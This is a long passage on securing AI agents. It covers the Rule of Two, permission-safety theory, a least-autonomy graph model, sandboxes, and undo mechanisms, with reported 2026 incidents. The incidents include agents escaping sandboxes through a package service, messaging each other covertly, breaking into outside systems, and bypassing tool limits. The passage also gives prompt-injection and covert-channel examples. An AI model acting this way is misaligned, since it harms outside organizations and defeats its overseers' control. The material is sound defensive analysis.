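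Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of vulnerability, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The vendors usually fixed it by closing the outgoing channel, but they cannot do that for users who combine tools from different suppliers. Some agents have all three parts by design. According to *ASTELD* (2026), Microsoft concluded in a security analysis that OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is one of them.

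Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the rule requires a person or some other reliable check to approve the agent's actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal data, such as an email containing instructions to delete the user's files.

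### Tasks the rule forbids

The rule permits many useful tasks, but it forbids some of the work people most want to hand over:

| Task | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or external messages | May run unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the inbox for its owner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research a topic on the web without logging in | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
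| Fix faults that colleagues report in private code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer customers' emails using their account records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay invoices that arrive by email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fix faults that strangers report in private code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the first row holds only if the summary can't load images or show links that carry data out.

A developer can sometimes make a forbidden task permissible by giving up part of it. Meta describes three versions of an email assistant. One reads messages only from trusted senders, one works in a test environment with no real data, and one sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. The first is still exposed to strangers' messages, because a trusted colleague can forward one. The second cannot answer real mail. The third works for internal mail, but it needs a person's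 approval to write to new customers. Parkinson and colleagues report that people approved 93% of prompts, which suggests that they may not look closely. Meta also warns about users who confirm blindly, and says that approval does not suit an agent running in the background.

An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. A planted instruction may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

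Memory can defeat a rule that applies to one session at a time. *ASTELD* describes how an attacker could have OpenClaw write a malicious instruction into its own memory files, where it would survive a restart. The next session might read no outside content and appear to have only two properties, yet start with the attacker's text. A developer therefore has to treat any memory that a session exposed to untrusted input can write to as untrusted input too. The rule also doesn't address mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong files.

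### The Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman theorem

The reachable set can also grow when permissions change. An assistant that cannot open the payroll might be able to add itself to a group that can. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman investigated whether an algorithm could determine in advance what access such changes might allow.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, meaning a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists that subject's rights to that object. A protection system consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, performs a fixed series of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's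 owner give another user the right to read it.

A command leaks a right r if it adds r to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands leads to a leak, and otherwise it is safe. By this definition even an owner's deliberate sharing is a leak, so an assessor first removes the owner and any other subjects trusted not to pass the right on. If r can still leak, someone can acquire it without their help. The theorem is:

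**No algorithm can decide, for every protection system, every starting table and every right r, whether the table is safe for r.**

The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and ownership rights link the squares in order. Other rights record the symbol in each square and the machine's current state. The commands carry out the machine's steps, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given machine reaches that state, which is a form of the halting problem.

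Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects this theorem. They also pointed out that the paper's definition of a leak includes cases where one command deletes a right and another later restores it. Under a more natural definition, a right leaks only if it appears in a cell that lacked it at the start. They showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether this kind of leak can occur, either.

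### Why simple permission systems are easier to check

The theorem rules out any method that works for every system, but it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe or to find a method for a restricted class. Harrison and colleagues found such a method for systems in which each command performs only one step. They called these systems unrealistic, since a command that creates a file cannot also make anyone its owner.

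Other restrictions still leave the problem undecidable or hard to solve. Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* state that it remains undecidable if commands can never take anything away. If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm exists, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the time required probably grows exponentially with their size. Franco and Gershenson assign the same class to the question of whether an agent with limited memory and running time will run a dangerous program.

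However, a well-chosen design can make the question easy to answer. The chapter "Foundational Results" in the textbook *Computer Security* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. An algorithm can decide whether that system is safe in time proportional to the system's size.

Developers choose the permission system, so they can choose one that is easy to check. If only a trusted human administrator can change the office assistant's permissions, the assessor can remove that administrator from the table. No remaining command then adds a right, so nothing can leak. If agents may also give sub-agents narrower copies of their own rights, the assessor can assume that each right has spread along every available connection, which is the worst case. An agent that can create accounts, edit groups and rewrite the access rules is much harder to assess. Such flexible rules may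 save an administrator work, but the company may be unable to find out what it has permitted.

Even a safe permission table doesn't show an agent's full authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen, because an agent that can read a file can send its contents to others without changing any entry in the table. An assessor therefore also has to trace what information agents can pass to one another.

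### Parisel's least-autonomy model

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to do this for a company with many agents. It represents the agents as nodes in a graph, where an arc from agent U to agent V means that U might influence V enough to matter.

An arc from agent U to agent V requires that U can write to a resource V can read, or that the two can communicate directly. The shared resource lets U influence V, but not the reverse. Parisel treats direct communication as influence in both directions, because a reply can carry a planted instruction back to the agent that sent the request.

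The second requirement is that the influence spans a large enough distance. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions below it and departments below those. The distance between actions a and b on two different resources is

d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2, set by the more sensitive resource. Ordinary resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart, and those that share a division but not a department are 1/8 apart. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, while F can at most double it, so two resources in the same division are always closer than two in different divisions. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero.

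If agents U and V interact through a shared resource, the model uses the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. If they communicate directly, it uses the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. The model draws an arc if this distance is at least a threshold, θ. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arcs.

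A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a second limit, τ.
2. The company has explicitly allowed every arc.
3. No connected agents form a forbidden combination. For example, an agent must not influence the agent that approves its access, and the company can name areas that must stay separate.

### Three agents and a salary list

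Suppose a company divides its office assistant into three agents. The inbox agent reads the sales division's mail from customers and writes their questions to a request folder in the personnel division. The records agent reads that folder and the personnel division's payroll. The reply agent sends mail through the sales division's account and exchanges messages directly with the records agent.

A stranger emails a request for the salary list, phrased as an instruction from the personnel manager. The inbox agent copies it to the folder, the records agent looks up the salaries and passes them on, and the reply agent mails them. The attack needs all three agents. The inbox agent cannot read salaries, the records agent cannot send mail, and the reply agent cannot access the payroll. A reviewer who applied the Rule of Two to each agent separately would approve all three. To find the problem, the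 reviewer would have to follow the stranger's text and the salaries from one agent to the next.

To find it with Parisel's model, we give the payroll a multiplier of 1.75, the value Parisel uses for confidential records such as audit evidence, and everything else a multiplier of 1. We set θ to 0.2 and τ to 0.5.

- The inbox agent can write to the request folder, and the records agent can read the payroll. Both are in the personnel division, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. This is above θ, so there is an arc from the inbox agent to the records agent.
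- The records agent and the reply agent communicate directly. The payroll and the outgoing mail are in different divisions, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. There is an arc in each direction.

| Agent | Largest distance among its own actions | Largest distance in its effective autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox agent | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Records agent | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Reply agent | 0 | 0.88 |

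Each agent's own permissions stay within the limit of 0.5, but its effective autonomy exceeds that limit. The inbox agent can reach both other agents, so its effective autonomy includes access to a stranger's text, the payroll and outgoing mail, which together make up the full trifecta.

### What the model leaves out

An arc shows only that one agent could influence another. The records agent might ignore every instruction in the request folder, or ordinary code might accept only a customer number from that folder. Successive arcs can also depend on different data, so a path through the graph does not prove that any information could travel its full length. Parisel presents the results as reasons to review a configuration and has so far illustrated the method only on an invented company.

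The distance is a rough guide to danger. Reading a file and deleting it have distance zero because they affect the same resource. The formula also doesn't account for which resources contain strangers' text or which lead outside the company. Cutting the link between the inbox and records agents, or the one between the records and reply agents, would stop the stranger's attack, but the remaining pair would still exceed τ. The company would have to cut both links, redesign the agents or accept a higher limit.

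The result even depends on how the company organizes its folders. If the request folder belonged to sales, the distance behind the first arc would be 0.88 instead of 0.22, although the agents could do the same things.

Parisel leaves the threshold θ to whoever sets the company's security policy. Lowering it adds arcs and produces more warnings to review. Raising it removes arcs, and in the example an increase from 0.2 to 0.25 deletes the one from the inbox agent to the records agent. The model would still flag the records and reply agents as a pair, but it would show the inbox agent as unconnected and within its limit, even though the stranger's email could still reach the payroll through the request folder.

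## Sandboxes: limits enforced outside the agent

Parisel's model, like the Rule of Two, assumes that each agent can do only what is on its list of permitted actions. That assumption is hard to maintain once an agent can run programs. If the office assistant is given a Python tool so it can add up invoices, a permission rule controls only whether it may use the tool. The programs it runs could open any file on the machine or contact any website without another tool call.

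A sandbox limits what a program can do, regardless of who wrote it or what the agent intends. The sandbox blocks a program that tries to open the payroll file by mistake, just as it blocks one that an attacker designed to steal it.

### The layers of a sandbox

The simplest layer is a separate user account with few rights. If the assistant's programs run under an account without access to the user's documents, the operating system blocks them from opening those documents. This protection relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and on whoever set each file's access rights. If someone has made the payroll file readable by every account, the assistant's programs can read it too. A separate account usually doesn't stop a program from using the network.

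A read-only file system lets programs read files but not change them, except in a small writable area such as a scratch folder. This stops a program from altering other software, and if the system empties the folder after each task, the program cannot leave anything behind for the next one. The program can still read every file in the sandbox, so the developer has to keep passwords out of it.

A network allow-list lets a program connect only to named destinations, so the program can't send data anywhere else. A program that adds up invoices doesn't need any destinations on its list. Data can still leak through a listed destination. If the list includes a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account, a program can upload the invoices to an attacker's account there.

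Containers and virtual machines bundle these limits. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, so the rest of the machine is not visible from inside. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program out. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to get out. A hypervisor usually gives a program much less to attack than a kernel does, but virtual machines need more memory and start more slowly than containers.

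In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested some of these layers against a program they wrote to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the program read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not open the file containing the key.

### Complete mediation

All of these layers depend on complete mediation, which means checking every access. A sandbox can achieve this more easily than a set of tool permissions can. Code can open a file in many ways, using different languages and libraries, but on an ordinary system they all end in a request to the kernel. A check at that point covers all of them, including any written later.

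Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, because the permission may have changed since. AgentBound's firewall has this weakness. It looks up the numerical address of each permitted website when a container starts, and from then on allows connections to those addresses. If a permitted site moves to a new address, the program loses access and someone will notice. If a different site takes over the old address, or shared it from the start, as sites on large hosting services often do, the program can probably reach that site too, without anyone being warned.

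### Lampson's confinement problem

A system can check only the channels its designers recognize as channels. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who wants to run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program's owner learn the data. The program might save the data in a file the owner can read, which an ordinary check can prevent. It might also hide some of the data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Or it might alternate between heavy and light computing to send a message, which the owner can read by observing how much the machine slows down. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel because nobody built it to carry information.

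Covert channels are often slow. Suppose a program in a sandbox can signal one bit per second to a cooperating program on the same machine. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, while a one-gigabyte file would take about 250 years. Slow channels therefore mostly threaten short secrets, and the surest protection is to keep those secrets out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes this precaution in the company's rules for outside organizations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.

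Lampson noted that total isolation would solve the problem, because a program that can't call any other program has nothing to pass data to. But such a program is of limited use. If it may call other programs, the customer has to trust or confine each one.

### AgentBound

AgentBound puts each MCP server, which would otherwise usually run unprotected on the user's machine, in a sandbox without changing its code:

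1. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The vocabulary is based on the permissions of Android phones.
2. When the server starts, the user approves specific resources, such as one folder or one web address. The user cannot approve a kind of access that the manifest omits.
3. AgentBound runs the server in a container that holds only those resources.

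Few developers would write manifests for thousands of existing servers by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from each server's code and documentation. They compared the results for 48 popular servers with manifests that two of the researchers had written. Across 17 kinds of access per server, 787 of the 816 entries (96.4%) matched.

That figure is high partly because most servers need only three or four of the 17 kinds of access, so even an empty manifest would have matched roughly 80% of the entries. Of the 48 manifests, 28 were identical to the human ones. Most of the errors were on the safer side. In 23 of the 29 mismatched entries, the model left out a kind of access that the human had included, so the server would fail at some task and its user would find out. The other six entries granted extra access.

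Bühler and colleagues also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. They report that 80.9% were correct, but that figure covers only the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 of whom accepted the manifest. One developer objected that a server should see only the settings it uses, not all those on the machine. AgentBound handles this in the second step, when the user approves specific resources.

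In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that needed a resource outside the permitted ones, but it could not block attacks that used only permitted resources. In one of these, a server presented as a tool for telling the time carried a description instructing the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments it made through a different server. The sandbox did not block this because the second server had permission to make payments. AgentBound added less than a millisecond per operation and a few tenths of a second when a server started.

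AgentBound relies on the container software Docker and on the Linux kernel, and a flaw in either could let a server escape the sandbox. It also installs each server's package before it restricts network access, so any code that runs during installation has no network limits.

### A permitted service that can act outside

Coding agents often need to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software. A developer who wants to keep an agent off the internet may let it contact only a service inside the company that downloads packages on request. The agent then appears to be isolated, because its allow-list has one entry.

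But the service has internet access, and it acts on the agent's requests. If the agent can get it to contact an address the agent chooses, the agent effectively has internet access too. The service is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. An assessor therefore has to count everything each permitted service can do on request as part of the agent's authority, and assume that the service has flaws. Stocking the service with approved packages in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet too is safer, but the agent will sometimes have to wait for a package that nobody has approved yet.

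### A file that a trusted program uses later

An agent may also affect the outside world after its sandbox has closed. Suppose a coding agent can write only to one project folder. Such folders often contain scripts and settings that the user's software runs automatically when the user opens or builds the project. If the agent has changed one, the change takes effect outside the sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. This can happen even when every check works as designed, because the agent is allowed to write the file and the user's software is allowed to run it.

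Lampson's rule now requires the user's software to be either confined or trustworthy. The developer can build and run the project in a second sandbox, or block the agent from writing files that other programs run automatically. A person can also review each change before it leaves the folder, although this gets harder as agents write more code. The risk depends on what the outside program does with the file. For example, a table of totals can mislead the person reading it, but it can't run commands.

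### Containment incidents in 2026

In the most serious incident of 2026, agents got out of their sandboxes through a package service they were allowed to use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company cut off many of its training and test sandboxes from the internet but let them contact this service. Between May and July, agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. A service meant to deliver software had become the kind of unintended channel that Lampson described.

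The agents ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's products and customer data were not affected. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

The tests themselves contributed, because agents that could not succeed by permitted means kept looking for other ways. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

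In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed messages and unauthorized internet access, but the leaders who responded to an outage of the package service in early July did not grasp the significance of these signs. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, and agents regained internet access that day. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the access to a misconfiguration. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was online, so Claude did not have to break out of it.

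The six runs affected three organizations. Anthropic could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed. In the worst case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed and ran in about an hour. Those systems trusted the package's public source, much as a user's software trusts a project folder.

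In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. Even so, it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

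When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise, and these affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while nine in 43 is about one in five. The first rate covers many tests in which internet access was at least possible, including runs where the model had no reason to look for it. The second comes from a single difficult test where the agent had internet access from the start. The second rate is probably the better guide to what a capable agent with an offensive task does when unconfined, though 43 runs of one test cannot establish a general rate.

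Other developers had similar incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model breached another company's systems during a test, and that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. OpenAI also paused a different unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In an earlier test, in April, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave its sandbox, and it succeeded, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). But the model also published details of what it had done.

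In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents Claude from reaching real websites during those tests, which another rule about how to behave on them would not have done.

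Newer models seem less likely to use an opening when they find one. In a simulation based on the summer's incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not hold in real use, because the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

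### When the sandbox may not hold

The bound on an agent's risk includes the probability that enforcement fails. For a sandbox, that probability has two factors:

P(failure) = P(opening exists) × P(agent uses it, given that it exists)

Suppose the sandbox has an opening in one run in 1,000. If the agent uses an opening 80% of the time, the sandbox fails in about one run in 1,250. At 30%, it fails in about one in 3,300. The same sandbox fails almost three times less often with the better-behaved model, but that gain depends on the model's behaviour, which the sandbox was supposed to make irrelevant. A developer who wants a bound that holds for any agent has to assume the agent will use every opening, and work on making openings rarer.

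Much of the work of securing a sandbox is routine. Several of the 2026 incidents began with an internet connection that someone had left open, by mistake or on purpose. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks would probably have caught the open connections, but OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which checking settings cannot find.

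Openings also tend to affect many runs at once. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same partner. The 3,000 clean runs needed to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000 have to be independent. If they all use the same configuration, they amount to a single test of whether that configuration is sound and provide little evidence about any other. OpenAI's agents made failures even less independent by telling one another how to get online.

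Adding layers also calls for caution, because the layers can fail together. Two layers that each fail once in 100 runs would both fail in the same run once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But a container inside another container shares its kernel, so a single kernel flaw could defeat both. A container inside a virtual machine comes closer to independence, though one administrator could still connect both to the internet by mistake.

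Monitoring can limit how long a failure lasts, but a monitor may repeat the agent's errors. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the incident with the malicious package because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A sandbox's block on network access does not depend on the model's reasoning, so the same error would not lift it.

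The incidents also raise the estimate of how much harm a failure can do. Test environments had looked safe because they contained only invented companies and data, and all the serious harm happened elsewhere. An agent with $10,000 in its account can lose only $10,000 while the sandbox holds. If it escapes and can break into other systems, the possible loss also includes whatever those systems control.

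## Requiring that actions can be undone

A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and no permission rule can pick out exactly which messages the office assistant should keep when it tidies an inbox. Because the assistant will sometimes choose wrongly, a reversibility rule lets it delete messages on its own only if it can restore them from a bin, and requires it to ask before emptying the bin.

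Without this requirement, the damage agents do is often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by wiping a drive or leaking a key. Of the reports that make clear whether recovery was possible, 40% describe damage that nobody could fully reverse. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to write about a lost drive than about a file they quickly restored.

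### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the right to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

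A message in the bin meets all three conditions. If only the IT department can restore the message, the assistant lacks permission to undo the deletion. If the assistant puts a wrong price on the company's website for an hour, it can restore the old page, but customers may already have ordered at the wrong price.

From these conditions they derive five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent. The examples here are for the office assistant:

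| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the calendar | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
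| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a contract to a customer | Never act alone |

An action gets the highest class that any of its effects requires, and the software treats a tool it does not recognize as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by arranging a backup, but no backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The software must confirm before each call that the backup exists, and if the backup fails, the original class applies again.

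Whether an action can be undone can depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three browsers.

### Restoring, compensating and limiting severity

A refund compensates for a mistaken payment without restoring the earlier state. Suppose the assistant pays a supplier twice and the supplier refunds the second payment a week later. The bank balance is right again, but the company went without the money for that week and someone had to write to the supplier.

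Database designers have used this distinction since the 1980s. In a pattern called a saga, a program splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step, so that it can, for example, cancel a booking if a later payment fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the distinction to agents and prove that once an agent has taken an action it can compensate for but not undo, no planning method can avoid the resulting loss if the user changes their mind. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that developers can reduce this loss only by changing the tools or postponing the action, not by using a better model.

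Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, which left an empty internal table behind. Most users would accept this tiny difference, but Waghmare and Sufi class creating a table as R2 because deleting it did not restore the earlier state exactly.

The severity of a mistake is separate from its reversibility. A $500 limit on payments caps the size of a mistaken payment but doesn't make it easier to reverse. Deleting a customer database may be fully reversible, yet the company could lose a day's business while it restores the backup. A thank-you email is irreversible but almost always harmless. If a company applied the R4 rule without considering severity, the assistant would have to ask before sending each thank-you email.

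### The agent's memory and the world

Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's own state (its context and beliefs) from the state of the world. Software can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, and many products offer a button for this, but doing so does not recall an email or return a payment.

Rewinding only the agent's memory can make things worse, because the agent forgets what it has already done. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent repeated an external action in all ten trials in which they restored it to an earlier point, and in none of ten without a restore. The record of external actions therefore has to be kept where the rewind does not affect it.

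Results from simulations can hide how hard it is to undo some real actions. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, added rollback to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In a game where the program walks along a cliff, rollback cut falls by 99.8%, from 2.2 per game to 0.004. In a taxi game, it cut illegal pick-ups and drop-offs by 99.9%. These gains came from rollback, and a learned estimate of how reversible each move was did not help. But both games take place on small grids where the simulator can easily put the player back, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer can't undo the email that way.

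### Saving the earlier state

The simplest mechanism is a snapshot, a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves the affected data before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes settings or writes to a database. Fokou acknowledges that this works only for things the system controls, and may not be able to reverse sent emails or calls to outside services.

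The agent must not be able to destroy the copies used to undo its actions. Many programmers rely on Git, which records versions of a project, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive ones.

The YoloFS system sits between an AI agent and the disk. It stores the agent's changes separately, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any snapshot, but only the user can apply the changes to the real files.

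Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the result, but the real files were still intact, so the user could reject the changes. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

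### Holding actions back until a check

Another approach is to delay the effects of an agent's actions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adapts the database idea of a transaction, a group of steps that takes effect only if all required conditions hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for what the agent has done so far.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Cordon*. It applies changes to a shadow copy of the files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks it as a whole, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards everything. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares to post the summary on Slack. Each step looks reasonable alone. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can detect that the message derives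 from a secret before sending it.

An agent without protection broke the rules on all 45 risky tasks. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not that it would catch unfamiliar kinds of harm.

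An outbox only postpones the moment when a message becomes irreversible. Once Cordon sends the message, it can at best keep a record and help someone compensate for its effects. Delay also does not suit every task, such as negotiating a delivery date, where an assistant has to send its first message before it can read the reply and write the second.

### Asking before an irreversible step

When neither a copy nor a delay is enough, a person has to decide in advance whether to allow the action. Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens anything in their home folder, because a program cannot "unread" a password. These prompts help only if the user considers each one, and people who see many prompts often stop doing so.

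Users also need to know what an undo button cannot reverse. The system in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews a rollback by listing the steps it can undo and marking those it cannot. Without such a preview, a user might press "undo", see the old document return and assume that an email already sent about it had also been recalled.

### Classifying 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, which means the tool changes nothing, and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that do change something are R4, and only 31 are R1. Each label reflects the broadest thing a tool can do, so many individual calls to an R4 tool would be less serious than the label suggests. The count also gives rarely used tools the same weight as popular ones.

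Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, because he is one of the two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. The sample also contained a large share of difficult cases. If it had matched the registry's mix of classes, agreement would have been about 74%, mainly because the draft and the review usually agreed on tools that change nothing.

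The disagreement is worst for R1, the class that matters most because it lets an agent change things without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 R1 labels and raised 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Many differences were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. A public list of tools probably cannot settle those questions, because the answers depend on how a company has set up its systems.

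Hints supplied with the tools are not a good substitute. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but classes derived from these hints differed from those in the draft for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. Converting the hints to classes also could not produce R2.

### What the replay shows

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and a customer-service test suite, and counted how often different rules would have made the agent pause to ask. The agents were based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Their session-aware rule uses both the reversibility classes and the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless all the destinations are on an allow-list.

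Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The session-aware rule would have paused all 29 actions. A rule that requires asking before any change would have paused 18, and one that requires asking only before high-severity actions would have paused nine. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the session-aware rule would have led to 1,904 questions, nine more than the rule covering any change.

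All 11 additional attacks involved fetching a web page, which can leak data. When the researchers treated web fetches as ordinary reading, the session-aware rule also caught only 18 attacks. The rule's advantage therefore came from recognizing possible leaks, not from judging more accurately which actions could be undone.

The replay cannot show how many attacks the rule would prevent. Nobody answered the rule's questions, and a person might have approved the attacker's action. Each recorded run also continued unchanged, whereas a live agent might have tried something else after a refusal. The comparison also leaves out the other 18 successful attacks. A rule that asked before every call would also have scored 29 out of 29, so the result means little without the number of questions the rule asked.

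When Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the system saved a backup before suitable file changes, the total in ordinary runs fell by only one, from 1,904 to 1,903. Few of the actions in these tests were private file edits, so backups might help a coding agent much more.

### Undoing an edit after someone else's work

Restoring a saved copy can itself cause damage if other people have worked on the file since it was saved. In one test, an agent edited a paragraph and a colleague then edited a different one. Restoring the copy brought back the original file exactly, but it erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test.

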